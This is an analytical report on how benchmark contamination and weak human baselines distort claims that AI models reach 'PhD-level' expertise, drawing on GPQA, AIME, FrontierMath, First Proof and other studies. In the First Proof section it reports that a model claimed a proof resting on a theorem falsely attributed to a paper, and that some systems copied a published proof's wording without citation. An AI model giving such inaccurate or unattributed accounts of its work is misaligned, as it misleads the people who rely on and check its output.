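Developers usually look for test questions in their training data by matching text. OpenAI searched for shared runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Such filters can find copies but can miss paraphrases and translations, which may share no long string with the original question.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues, 2026) measured how much gets through. The researchers studied Olmo 3, a model whose makers publish its training data. They searched a 1% sample of the text from the main phase of training, and all of the data from the later phases, for "semantic duplicates", which are training items that are worded differently from a test item but would teach a model how to solve it. A program ranked the training items by similarity of meaning, and a language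 model judged the closest matches.

Every task in MBPP, a test of short Python programs, had at least one semantic duplicate in the data, as did about 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming contest site. The researchers ran several published filters on these duplicates. No single filter removed more than 6.5% of them, and all the filters together removed 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones. The Soofi consortium now screens its data for shared strings of words, which is unlikely to catch another set of reworded questions. Its other new safeguard, a list of approved parts for each benchmark, addresses the cause of the mistake.

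Some semantic duplicates are more like common exercises than leaked exams. One MBPP task asks for a function that flattens a nested list, turning lists within lists into a single list. The matching training document contains a different function that does the same thing. Most programming students write such a function at some point, and few people would call that cheating.

To find out how much such material raises scores, Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the items in MuSR, a set of reasoning puzzles told as stories. Accuracy rose from 66% to between 86% and 88% on both halves, including the half without duplicates in the training data. On a related test of detective stories, accuracy stayed at about 28%. The researchers call this "shallow generalization", because the model improves at the whole test but not at similar ones. The detective test is a weak check,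 however, because random guessing would score about 24% on it, and a model scoring so close to chance may have too little ability for any improvement to show.

They also tried using fewer rewordings, replacing 500 of 10,000 ordinary training examples with four rewordings of each of 125 MuSR items. Three small models trained on this mix scored 10 to 11 points higher on the other 125 items than they did when trained without the rewordings. For Olmo 3, part of the difference arose because the version trained without rewordings got worse towards the end of training.

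This dose was an estimate of how often duplicates occur naturally, but the estimate came from MBPP, whose elementary tasks are common in programming text. The researchers could find no natural duplicates of MuSR in Olmo 3's data, and versions of GPQA's specialist questions are probably much rarer than versions of MBPP's tasks. The effect also depends on the test. Rewordings of logic-grid puzzles gave Olmo 3 almost no benefit, and one heavily altered set lowered its accuracy by more than eight points. But duplicates of MBPP tasks raised its score on HumanEval from 55% to 67%, so the model had learned something about programming beyond MBPP itself. Spiesberger and colleagues warn against taking their results as proof that progress on benchmarks is "illusory".

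### Looking for signs in the model's answers

Outsiders don't have access to the training data, so they have to look for contamination in a model's behaviour. One method is to change a question slightly and see whether the model still gets it right. For example, if 97 in the AIME problem were changed to 95, *b* + 7 would have to divide 58. The possible bases would then be 22 and 51, and the answer would be their sum, 73. A model that had memorised the answer to the original would still give 70.

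A correct answer would not show that the model hadn't seen the problem before, though, because a model that had trained on the Quora question could use the same method with the new numbers. Balunovic and colleagues make this objection to altered questions in general, since the changed version still relies on the same reasoning. A wrong answer isn't conclusive either, because an alteration may make a problem harder.

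*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2026) proposes a different check, which puts example questions from a dataset in the prompt and measures how the model's confidence changes. The examples usually increase confidence if the dataset is new to the model, but may reduce it if the model trained on that dataset, because they disrupt what it has memorised. A positive result is evidence that the model has seen the dataset, but it doesn't show how many points this added to the model's score.

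Researchers can also compare scores on older and newer questions of the same kind. A model that does much better on questions published before its training than on later ones may have seen the older ones. This comparison works only if the two sets are equally hard, and it can't detect contamination that affects both. The safest method is to test the model on questions written after it was trained.

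### MathArena's use of new contests

Balunovic and colleagues designed MathArena around mathematics contests, because these publish new problems every year and the organisers try to make sure that the problems are original. The MathArena team runs current models on the problems, usually within hours or a few days of the contest. Each model tries each problem four times, and its score is the average. A program checks final answers, and the team inspects cases where a second check by a language model disagrees. In the public rankings, the team flags any model released after the contest. By the time of the 2025 paper, it had tested more than 50 models on 162 problems from seven competitions.

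To look for contamination, the researchers compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams, using human results to adjust for difficulty. If a model did as well as the top 5% of students in 2025, for example, it should have done about as well as the top 5% in 2024. Many models beat this prediction on the 2024 exams, often by 10 to 20 points. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview beat it by about 40. The gaps were much smaller for HMMT, a student tournament run from Harvard and MIT. It is less well known than AIME, so its questions are less likely to be in training data.

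There is good evidence that AIME 2024 was contaminated, but the size of the effect is uncertain. Each year has only 30 problems, so a model that solves about 70% of them could get two scores as much as 23 points apart by chance alone, although the adjustment for human results should reduce this. Models also tend to find the same problems easy, so a gap that many models share may be partly due to which problems were chosen in 2024. A gap of 40 points is much less likely to be due to chance.

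Even a new contest can include problems that closely resemble older ones, as AIME 2025 did. A company could in theory update a model in the hours between the contest and the model's evaluation, but Balunovic and colleagues think this very unlikely because training takes much longer. A larger limitation is that developers can train later models on the problems once they are online. AIME 2025 is therefore a fresh test for a model released in January 2025 but not for one released that August.

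### Answers found during the test

Models that can search the web may find test answers even if their training data contained none. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied this in AI agents that search the web, read pages and write up what they find. They distinguish three kinds of leak, in increasing order of seriousness:

- The search results include addresses of sites that host the benchmark or similar exam material.
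- The agent opens a page that contains the question, or the passage it came from, without the answer.
- The agent opens a page that contains both the question and the answer.

The researchers detected suspicious addresses by matching them against a list, and copied questions by measuring the longest stretch of text that a page shared with the question. A language model judged whether a page revealed the answer. On one dataset checked by hand, the model found 83% of the leaked answers and raised no false alarms. An earlier detection method matched only addresses on Hugging Face, so it missed forums and exam-preparation sites and could not determine whether a page contained the answer.

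Most of the experiments used Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, where some of the researchers work. It was tested on six medical question sets, including 149 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On MedMCQA, an older set that many websites copy, it found pages with the answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. Google's Gemini Deep Research, a commercial product, also visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical exam.

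Wang and colleagues report that leaks raised scores by up to 4%, with the largest effect on Humanity's Last Exam. That figure matches the difference between the agent's 24.8% on all 149 questions and its 20.8% on the 77 where it encountered no suspicious web address. The estimate is rough because the two scores cover different sets of questions, and those that led to benchmark sites may have been easier. The agent found the answer to only three of the 149 questions, so direct copying could explain at most two percentage points. On two of the other datasets, it did worse on questions with suspicious addresses than on those without.

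Web access can legitimately improve a score, and most of the gain on Humanity's Last Exam is probably legitimate. Without search, Tongyi's agent scored 15.4% on the 149 questions, 9.4 points less than with it. According to Wang and colleagues, web access raised Grok 4's score on the exam from 25.4% to 38.6%. A doctor or chemist would also look things up, so a test with search can be closer to real work than one without. But the gain is not legitimate if the model finds a copy of the answer instead of information that helps it solve the problem. Outsiders need a record of the pages it visited to check which it found.

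### OpenAI's access to FrontierMath

Keeping questions private avoids most of these problems, but some people still have access to them. Epoch AI lets models search the web during FrontierMath because the answers shouldn't be online. But OpenAI, whose models take the test, paid for it. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, OpenAI has 28 of the 48 unpublished problems in the original Tier 4, along with their solutions, and Epoch AI withholds the other 20.

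A company with this access could train a model on the problems or use them to choose between versions of it. Balunovic and colleagues object that selective access is unfair to competitors and that outsiders can't verify results on private problems. The 20 withheld problems partly address these objections, because an OpenAI model that had benefited from access should do better on the other 28.

An early result showed no such advantage. Across two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved eight different problems, five of them among the 20 withheld. That is 25% of the withheld problems, compared with 11% (three of 28) of those OpenAI had. These numbers are small, and if access made no difference and all the problems were equally hard, at least five of the eight would come from the withheld group about 18% of the time. The result is evidence against a large benefit from access but can't exclude a small one. GPT-5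 Pro scored 13% in each run, and OpenAI has since reported 98% for GPT-6 Astra on the corrected version of Tier 4. If that score covers the withheld problems too, GPT-6 Astra's scores on the two groups must be nearly equal.

### How many points contamination is worth

These studies used different models and tests, so they support only a rough estimate. Contamination probably adds between zero and 10 points to a leading model's score on a widely copied test. A gain of 10 to 20 points is plausible on a famous contest paper that has been online for a year or more. QwQ-32B-Preview's 40-point gap shows that individual models can gain much more, but the results on HMMT and the withheld FrontierMath problems suggest that the effect is often small.

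The overall rise in scores is much larger. On the AIME 2025 papers, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, averaged 11.7%. O3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, averaged 86.7%, slightly above the 84.4% that MathArena gives for the top 1% of human participants. Both models came out before the contest, so neither could have trained on the papers. O3-mini solved 26 of the 30 problems on average, so even if it solved all eight that had online lookalikes, it must have averaged at least 18 of the other 22, or 82%. On HMMT 2025, where the researchers found only one lookalike, GPT-4o scored 5.8% and o3-mini 67.5%.

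GPQA Diamond has no yearly edition, so nobody can check its scores in the same way. Rewordings may well have added some points to some models' scores, as they probably did for Soofi S. But the best GPQA scores have risen by more than 50 points since 2023, far more than contamination usually adds. Models' later success with new olympiad proofs and unpublished research problems also suggests that most of the improvement is real.

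Contamination matters much more for deciding which model is best. On Vals AI's final GPQA Diamond list, the gap between first and third place is less than two questions, so a developer that had unknowingly trained on rewordings of two or three difficult questions could have gained enough to change the order.

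## How the human comparison scores were obtained

Even if a model's score is correct and contamination did little to raise it, the claim that the model matches experts depends on what the experts scored. To get a human baseline, researchers have to decide whom to recruit and how many, whether people answer only questions in their own field, what to pay them, how much time to allow, and whether they may search the web or write code. Then they have to combine many people's answers into one score.

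### Averages, best scores and pooled scores

Suppose five chemists take a 100-question test, and each independently has a 70% chance of getting any question right. Their average score will be about 70%. The best of the five will probably score about 75%, through luck alone. If they vote on each question, the majority will choose the right answer about 84% of the time. If researchers count a question as solved when at least one chemist gets it right, the group will score nearly 100%. A model that scores 80% would therefore score higher than the average chemist and the best one, but lower than the group under either majority voting or the at-least-one rule.

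Published comparisons don't always measure models against the same kind of human score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* uses the best human expert's score for MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images, but for GPQA Diamond it uses the group score of the experts who checked the questions. The leading model scored 0.4 percentage points below the best expert on MMMU, while the top score on GPQA Diamond was about 12 points above the expert group's. Part of that contrast may come from the different kinds of human score.

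Human and model scores can also be compared fairly only if both were obtained under the same rules. OpenAI said in its o1 announcement that it had entered a version of the model with extra programming training in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. Under the contestants' rules (ten hours, six problems and 50 submissions per problem), the model scored 213 points and ranked in the 49th percentile. When OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem, it scored 362, above the threshold for a gold medal, but that score can't fairly be compared with the students' because they were limited to 50.

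### Four expert scores for GPQA

People cite at least four figures as the experts' score on GPQA. These come from two groups of people and two sets of questions. The table compares each with o1's single-attempt score of 77.3% on the Diamond set.

| Expert score | Who answered | Questions | o1's 77.3% is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | GPQA's expert validators | All 546 collected | 12.3 points higher |
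| 74% | The same validators, with credit for mistakes they acknowledged | All 546 collected | 3.3 points higher |
| 69.7% | PhDs recruited by OpenAI | 198 Diamond | 7.6 points higher |
| 81.2% | GPQA's expert validators | 198 Diamond | 3.9 points lower |

The model beats three of the four. But only the last two scores are for the questions o1 answered, and they give opposite verdicts.

According to the lead author's NYU post, the 65% is the validators' accuracy on all the questions the project collected, before any filtering. Other sources, such as *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), often report it as accuracy on the 448-question main set. The validators had PhDs or were working towards them, so this "PhD-level" baseline includes students.

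The 74% is the 65% figure adjusted for mistakes that validators later recognised. Validators disagreed with the question writer 35% of the time. GPQA's makers read all of their responses and found that in a quarter of these cases the validator had acknowledged or described their own mistake. Adding a quarter of 35%, or about 9 points, to 65% gives 74%. This is a reasonable estimate of how many questions are sound, but nobody achieved it as a score. To compare a model with it fairly, researchers would have to give the model credit for mistakes it recognised afterwards. *Sanity Checks* wrongly says the adjustment left out questions that the experts had found to be flawed.

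The 69.7% score comes from experts OpenAI recruited. The o1 announcement describes them only as "experts with PhDs". It doesn't give their number or fields, what OpenAI paid them, how long they had, or whether they could look things up. A press report reposted by Human Progress as *In awe scientists impressed by latest ChatGPT model o1* gives their score as "just under 70%".

The Inspect Evals page lists a human baseline of 69.7% "from the paper", meaning the original GPQA paper, but the figure comes from an OpenAI test with almost no published details. The GPQA paper came out in November 2023, ten months before OpenAI announced its result, and the page's introduction gives the experts' accuracy as 65%. Readers who trust the attribution will assume that the 69.7% comes from an academic study whose methods are public.

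OpenAI's *Evaluating AI's ability to perform scientific research tasks* (2025) says that GPT-4 scored 39% when GPQA came out, "below the expert baseline of 70%", but doesn't say where the 70% comes from. It appears to be the rounded score of the experts OpenAI recruited, not a figure from GPQA's makers. GPT-4 was far below the experts whichever of the four figures is used, so the source of the 70% doesn't change the conclusion.

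The result favours o1 over OpenAI's experts but is not conclusive. If the experts' 69.7% represents one answer to each question, they got 138 of the 198 right and o1 got about 153. Two equally good test-takers whose mistakes were unrelated would differ by at least that much about 9% of the time.

Stanford HAI uses the remaining figure, 81.2%. By that standard, OpenAI's o3 was the first model to beat the experts, scoring 87.7% in late 2024. OpenAI had already said in September that o1 was the first, which is correct for the different baseline it used.

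### How the choice of questions changed the scores

The validators' 81.2% is hard to interpret because their answers helped determine which questions went into the Diamond set. Suppose every expert has a 70% chance of getting each question right, and two experts answer every question. Both will be right on about 49% of the questions. If the makers keep only those, the two experts will score 100% on the finished test, while a new expert with the same ability will score about 70%.

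The actual rule was looser, because it also admitted questions that one validator had got wrong through a demonstrable mistake. *Sanity Checks* leaves out this exception, but without it the validators would have scored 100%. Every Diamond question still had at least one validator who answered correctly, so their average could not have been below 50%, however little they knew. If the 81.2% is the average of both validators' answers, they were both right on about 62% of the questions, and the other 38% qualified through the exception.

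The example exaggerates the problem in one respect, because it treats all questions as equally hard. Some of the questions GPQA rejected were flawed or had no clear answer, and new experts would have struggled with those too. That alone should make the Diamond questions somewhat easier for new experts than the whole collection. But GPQA also removed questions that outsiders could answer, and many of those were probably easy for experts. Neither the 65% nor the 81.2% shows what new experts would score on the Diamond set.

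The same effect lowered the non-experts' score. The original GPQA paper reports that they got about 22% of the Diamond questions right, less than the 25% expected from guessing. They were highly skilled people with unrestricted web access, and they scored 34% on the wider collection. They did worse than chance on the Diamond set because the makers kept a question only if at most one of its three non-experts had answered it correctly. This rule capped their recorded score at 33%, however many answers they knew.

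The size of the effect is easy to estimate. If each non-expert has a chance *p* of getting a question right, the chance that all three are wrong is (1 − *p*)³, and the chance that exactly one is right is 3*p*(1 − *p*)². Only these questions survive, and the non-experts' score on them is

recorded score = *p*/(1 + 2*p*)

Under the selection rule, pure guessers (*p* = 25%) would have a recorded score of about 17%, and people with *p* = 34% would score about 20%, close to the reported 22%. The rule alone can therefore explain most of the drop from 34% to 22%. The 22% score does not show that the questions are so misleading that clever outsiders would do better by guessing.

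OpenAI's experts answered after the set was complete, so selection did not inflate their score in this way. They scored 11.5 points lower than the validators. That is consistent with the selection effect, but the two groups may also have differed in skill, effort or time. In principle, OpenAI's group is the better comparison for o1, but outsiders can't check how the company tested these experts.

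The validators' overall score is also a demanding standard for a model in one respect, because it combines the work of physicists, chemists and biologists who each answered questions in their own field. A chemist who got 70% of the 93 Diamond chemistry questions right, and 34% of the 105 questions in physics and biology, would score about 51% overall. A model that matches the validators' score has done as well as a panel of specialists, which is more than could be expected of one person with a PhD.

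Leading models now outscore these experts on GPQA Diamond whichever baseline is used. In September 2026, Vals AI listed Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 95.45%, about 14 points above even the validators' inflated 81.2%. The choice of baseline still affects the date when models overtook the experts, and none of the baselines measures how the models compare with the best individual specialists.

### The FrontierMath contest at MIT

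To get a human baseline for FrontierMath, Epoch AI held a contest at MIT in spring 2025. Around forty people competed in eight teams of four or five. Entrants had to show exceptional mathematical ability, for example with a PhD or a very strong record in undergraduate competitions. Each team had four and a half hours for 23 problems. They could search the internet and write code, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask anyone outside the team. Epoch AI's call for entrants, *FrontierMath competition*, promised $150 to each participant and prizes from a pool of $10,000.

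The average team solved 19% of the problems, or between four and five. OpenAI's o4-mini, at its medium reasoning setting, solved five (22%). The stronger teams solved about six. The pooled score, which counts every problem that at least one team solved, was eight (35%). The model beat the average team by less than one problem and was three behind the pooled score. It didn't solve any problem that all eight teams had missed.

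According to Epoch AI, the average team score probably understates what a team with all the relevant knowledge would achieve, because the advanced problems came from four fields and no team had an expert in every one. Epoch AI considers the pooled score too generous because it gives people eight attempts at each problem, while o4-mini had one. It judged that the fairest human score on these problems was between 20% and 30%, a range that includes o4-mini's 22%.

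Epoch AI chose the problems partly to suit the participants. Seven were accessible to strong undergraduates, and the other sixteen matched the specialists' fields. This made sense for comparing reasoning, because no mathematician knows every area that FrontierMath covers, but it removed some of the model's advantage in breadth of knowledge. The percentages measure the share of problems solved, whereas the prizes depended on points. An advanced problem earned two points and a general one earned one, with a bonus point for each field in which a team solved something. A team trying to win therefore had reason to spend time on a hard problem even if it could have solved two easier ones.

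A team of five had 22.5 person-hours, or about one person-hour per problem, while a typical FrontierMath problem would take a specialist several hours. Participants who answered a survey spent about 40 minutes on average on their favourite problem. The model, o4-mini, took between 5 and 20 minutes on each problem. Epoch AI thinks extra time would have helped people more than the model.

Research-level problems made up 70% of the contest but 40% of FrontierMath at the time. To estimate how people would do on the full benchmark, Epoch AI reweighted the results to match the benchmark's mix of problems. This raised the average team's score to about 30% and the pooled score to 52%. Based on these scores, Epoch AI suggested a human baseline of 30% to 50%.

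That range is doubtful, as Epoch AI partly acknowledges. The same weighting gives o4-mini about 37%, but the model had scored only 19% on the full benchmark. The easier contest problems may have been unusually easy for their level, which would inflate everyone's adjusted score. If the human scores were inflated by the same proportion as the model's, the range would be about 15% to 27%. The range is also uncertain because Epoch AI later corrected 42% of FrontierMath, so some of the 23 contest problems probably had faulty statements or answers. A wrong answer key would have lowered both the teams' and the model's scores.

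Because the contest had only 23 problems, it suggests only that in spring 2025 o4-mini was roughly level with small teams of very good mathematicians working quickly. Newer models have gone far beyond that level. GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored 98% on the harder Tier 4.

### When the baseline is a school student

The human scores for AIME and the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) come from school students, so they aren't a baseline for PhDs. The conditions are well documented, since contestants sit the same paper under the same rules, and they have strong reasons to do their best. These baselines are better controlled than those of most benchmarks.

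In July 2026, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest* that two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu (known in English as RedNote), had announced perfect scores on that year's IMO. Seven of the 666 human contestants also had perfect scores, according to NDTV's *AI Just Solved One Of World's Toughest School Math Test Perfectly* (2026). The two companies' systems therefore matched the top 1% of a group already selected from the best young mathematicians in each country.

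This result is very weak evidence of how the systems compare with people who have doctorates, because PhDs don't take the IMO. Many of them would probably do worse than the seven students, since the contest rewards speed and recent practice with a particular style of problem. A system with a perfect score might well beat most mathematics PhDs on those six problems, but if a sixteen-year-old can too, the contest isn't measuring what PhDs learned during their doctorates. If an IMO score made a model "PhD-level", the seven students would be PhD-level as well, and most of them probably aren't yet in the sense that matters to a university or an employer.

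### What audits of human baselines have found

Problems with human baselines predate chatbots. In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?* (2023), Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues examined claims that AI systems had overtaken people at natural language understanding (NLU). One of their main cases was SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tasks. The best systems beat the human baseline on six of them.

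On most of the tasks, people answered far fewer questions than the systems. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, the human score came from 100 questions, or about 3% of the test. Most tasks combined people's answers by majority vote, which usually raises the human score, but one used an average. Reported pay ranged from $3.60 to $23.75 an hour, and some tasks had no pay information. Online workers earned $3.60 an hour on a reading test where the best systems scored well above people. Declerck and colleagues suggest that low pay may help explain the gap.

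They contrast these studies with the chess match between IBM's Deep Blue and Garry Kasparov, where "superhuman" had a clear meaning because the machine played the strongest human available. On SuperGLUE, it often meant better than a small group of online workers about whom readers knew little. The systems in that study are long obsolete, and GPQA's well-paid specialists are a great improvement on the cheapest baselines it examined. But readers also know little about the people behind OpenAI's 69.7%, because the company published almost nothing about them.

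A more recent audit, *HumanVQA* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), found that such gaps are still common. It reviewed 101 reports that introduced tests of visual question answering, in which a person or model answers questions about an image. Only 49 reports included a human baseline, and 28 of those didn't give the number of participants. One report stated a time limit, and one gave the screen resolution. The researchers note that these are gaps in documentation. Some of the studies may have been careful, but readers can't tell which from the reports.

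They also ran an experiment to find out how much the missing details matter. They gave 960 questions from ten existing tests to 153 people under four conditions, keeping the questions and images the same. People saw the image either for 80 milliseconds or for as long as they liked, and they saw the question either before the image or only after it. In the main online study, where each question had two options, average accuracy ranged from 66.9% when people saw the image for 80 milliseconds and the question afterward to 81.0% when they saw the question first and had unlimited viewing time. On one of the ten tests the difference was 24 points.

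The conditions also affected how the models compared with people. Of the 20 models that Kang and colleagues tested, 13 beat people who had only glimpsed the image, but only six beat people who knew the question and could take their time. A company could therefore have accurately called seven of these models either "better than humans" or "worse than humans". An 80-millisecond glimpse is extreme, and few test-makers would choose it for a headline comparison. The experiment also used images, so its percentages don't carry over to written science questions. But time and tools probably matter at least as much when a question takes half an hour to answer.

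The published human score for V*, a test of finding small details in large images, was also very different from the new result. The published score was 98.95%, but people in the new study reached at most 60.6% on a sample of the questions, even though they had only two options to choose from. They couldn't enlarge the images, and some details may have been too small to see on their screens. Either score could be fair under its own conditions, but a model that scores 80% would be well below the published human score and well above the new one.

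*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many people took part in the human baseline, their qualifications and how they were recruited. Developers should also report the resources people could use and any differences between the human test and the AI one. If there is no human baseline, they should explain why one would not be appropriate or feasible. This last requirement is useful for cases like OpenAI's 2025 post on scientific research tasks, which introduced FrontierScience, a new set of expert-written questions, and gave scores for several models but no human score on the same questions.

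*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared reports on three leading models from spring 2025 with the STREAM reporting standard. All three developers included several of the recommended details, but inconsistently, and some details were missing from every report. Because the reports predate STREAM, the comparison shows what normal practice was, not whether developers ignored the standard.

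Wei and colleagues published a more general checklist for human baselines in 2025. *Position*, a 2026 paper by Kulveit and colleagues, argues for testing people and AI systems as teams. Citing Wei and colleagues, it reports that machine learning researchers typically treat a problem as "solved" once a system working alone beats the human baseline. If the baseline is too low, they may stop working on the problem too early, which is why such a checklist matters.

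Which people to recruit depends on the claim, so good documentation can't settle that choice. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) proposes comparing AI systems with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. This suits the paper's purpose of finding out whether a system has the full range of ordinary human mental abilities. It would be a poor baseline for a "PhD-level" claim, because most adults have never studied graduate physics.

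Burnell and colleagues also propose reporting the percentage of people that a system outperforms on the same tasks, with the same instructions and tools. This would suit such claims very well, because an average hides how much people differ. If PhD chemists averaged 70% on a test, a model that scored 75% might have beaten nearly all of them or only slightly more than half, depending on how widely their scores were spread. None of the four GPQA figures includes that information.

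### TasteVal's expert comparison

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, October 2026) has one of the more carefully built expert baselines. It is meant to measure judgement in AI research, specifically how well a model designs experiments and draws conclusions from the results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight research tasks and recruited 24 people with research experience directly related to them. The recruits had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. At least two experts attempted each task.

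Before starting, each expert spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading about the relevant field and wrote a short literature review. At this stage they had only a general summary of the problem. This preparation makes the comparison fairer, because a language model starts with broad knowledge of published research, while even a good specialist may not have read the latest papers on a neighbouring topic.

The experts then worked under the same limits as the models: 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within 120 hours of real time. Both experts and models described their experiments to a separate AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the code, ran the experiments and reported the results. Models therefore gained no advantage over experts by coding faster. Jaffe and Sherburn didn't tell the programmer whether its instructions came from a person or a model. Experts couldn't use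 AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

The baseline for each task is the best attempt by any expert. With 24 people and eight tasks, this is the best of about three attempts on average, whereas a model's result is an average over six runs. This favours the experts, and the best model still came out ahead, so Jaffe and Sherburn could not have produced that result by choosing a weak human average. However, a larger group of experts would probably have set a higher baseline, and the best of three is far from the best in the field.

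The comparison is less even on cost. An expert attempt cost $9,123 on average, including salary at $119 an hour, while a run by the best model cost $282. Jaffe and Sherburn think the model might have done much better with a budget as large as the experts'. The researchers keep the tasks private to prevent contamination, so outsiders can't examine them.

Expert baselines are expensive, which limits what researchers can test. On four of the tasks, Jaffe and Sherburn tried a harder version in which they didn't tell the models the scoring rule, since real research rarely comes with a clear one. No experts attempted this version, so the researchers had to compare the models with experts who had known the rule. The result could therefore give only a lower limit on how the models would compare with people who hadn't been told the rule either.

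## What test scores predict about expert work and future progress

The last premise in the argument from a score to expertise is that test-takers who do well tend to have the other abilities of experts. Researchers cannot assume this of a model as they would of a person, so they have compared models' scores across many benchmarks and given models tasks closer to expert work.

### Many benchmarks on one scale

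Models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others, which is the best general argument for the premise. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used this pattern in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to place 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations, because most models had been tested on only some of the benchmarks.

Their method resembles the way chess websites rate puzzles as well as players. A player who solves hard puzzles gets a high rating, and so does a puzzle that strong players fail. Ho and colleagues give each model a capability *C*, and each benchmark a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*. The predicted score is

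score = 1/(1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

where exp(*x*) means *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power *x*. This produces an S-shaped curve. The predicted score is 50% when the model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, close to 0% for much weaker models and close to 100% for much stronger ones. The slope depends on how much the questions vary in difficulty. If they are all about equally hard, a small gain in capability takes a model from failing most of them to passing most of them.

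A program adjusts all these numbers until the predicted scores fit the real ones as closely as possible. Only the differences between capability and difficulty matter, so the researchers set the zero point at the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning. The method can compare two models that took none of the same tests, as long as other models' scores link their tests.

On this scale GPT-4 is at 1.60, GPT-4o at 1.77, o1 at 2.28 and GPT-5 at 2.65. This single number per model predicts benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 recorded scores, the method accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average.

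Ho and colleagues also compared their capability scale with time horizons published by the research group METR. A time horizon measures how long people need for the tasks, mostly in software, that a model can complete at a given success rate. Scores on the capability scale accounted for 85% of the variation in time horizons on a logarithmic scale. Scores on the science questions in GPQA Diamond alone accounted for 75%, compared with 62% for a typical benchmark. Defenders of expert-level claims can reasonably cite this as evidence that a model's score on science questions was a fairly good guide to the length of the software tasks it could finish.

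But the models came out over several years in which nearly every AI ability improved, so a correlation across generations doesn't show that, of two current models, the one with the higher GPQA score also does better work. Similarly, children's reading scores rise with their shoe sizes because both increase with age, but among ten-year-olds shoe size is a poor predictor of reading. The single scale also misses some differences between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues also acknowledge that their benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning and often lack realism.

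### Research problems in mathematics

First Proof, a project run by mathematicians, tests AI systems on problems from mathematicians' research. *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) describes the project's second round, which ended in June 2026. Specialists in ten areas of mathematics each contributed a problem they had solved but not published, with a proof of at most eight pages.

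The organisers ran four AI systems themselves, so that nobody could help the systems, and gave each one 24 hours. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro answered from a single prompt. The other three were harnesses, programs that call public models many times and have them check and improve the answers. Thirty specialists graded the anonymised proofs much as journal referees would. A proof passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions.

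ProofCouncil, a harness built mainly at ETH Zurich and Aarhus University, got passing grades on six problems. It returned nothing on a seventh because OpenAI's service kept failing. The organisers thought it would plausibly have passed that one too, since its main component, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, did. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro and a harness from UCLA each passed five problems. A harness from Princeton, which had technical faults, passed one.

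The time people had needed for a problem was a poor predictor of how the systems would do on it. Joshua Greene and Duncan McCoy had put four to five months of serious effort into Problem 6, and two systems gave essentially flawless proofs. Larry Guth had proved the statement in Problem 4 in about two weeks, using a third of his working time, but no system made substantial progress on it. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro claimed a solution that relied on a theorem it attributed to one of Guth's earlier papers, but the paper doesn't contain that theorem. The contributor of Problem 10 considered it a good marker for a strong third- or fourth-year graduate student, who might need two or three weeks. No system passed. Because the systems failed a doctoral student's problem but solved one that took two established mathematicians months, "PhD-level" is a poor description of them.

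Closeness to published work seems to have mattered more. Three systems solved Problem 2 by adapting the published proof of a similar result, and some of their solutions copied its wording line by line without citing it. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) reports that Lauren Williams, one of the organisers, thought the unsolved problems tended to be further from anything in the literature. ProofCouncil also showed some originality on Problem 5, which concerns an equation with random disturbances. It took a different route from the three human authors, who had needed four to five weeks, and proved a stronger intermediate result.

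First Proof tests only whether a system can prove a statement that someone else has chosen. Abouzaid and colleagues consider discovering new conjectures and definitions at least as important, but they have no concrete proposal for testing it.

Results improved quickly. In the third round, in October, ProofCouncil solved nine of ten new problems and GPT-6 Astra, used directly, solved seven (First Proof, 2026). Every problem was solved by at least one system. Astra's ten attempts cost $36 in total, compared with $117 for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro in June. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) explains that referees now scored correctness, exposition and attribution separately. They found the citations adequate in only four of Astra's ten solutions. The only system built on an open-weight model, Kimi K3, solved none of the problems. The two rounds used different problems, so the gain from June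 to October is only a rough measure of progress.

### "C–" and "humans won"

News coverage can also make AI look weaker than the evidence does, as it did after the June round. *AI scores a 'C–' on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026), in Scientific American, reported that the best system had answered six or seven of the ten problems correctly. An American teacher might well give 65% or 70% a low grade because school tests cover what the class has learned, and a good student can expect to get nearly everything right. First Proof's problems came from ten specialised areas of research, and a mathematician with a PhD in one of them would probably have failed most of the test. The organisers had also tried the problems on several strong models in April, and those models had solved none of the final ten. Howlett's article is much fairer than its headline, explaining how the referees decided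 what counted as correct and calling the models useful but "deeply flawed" assistants.

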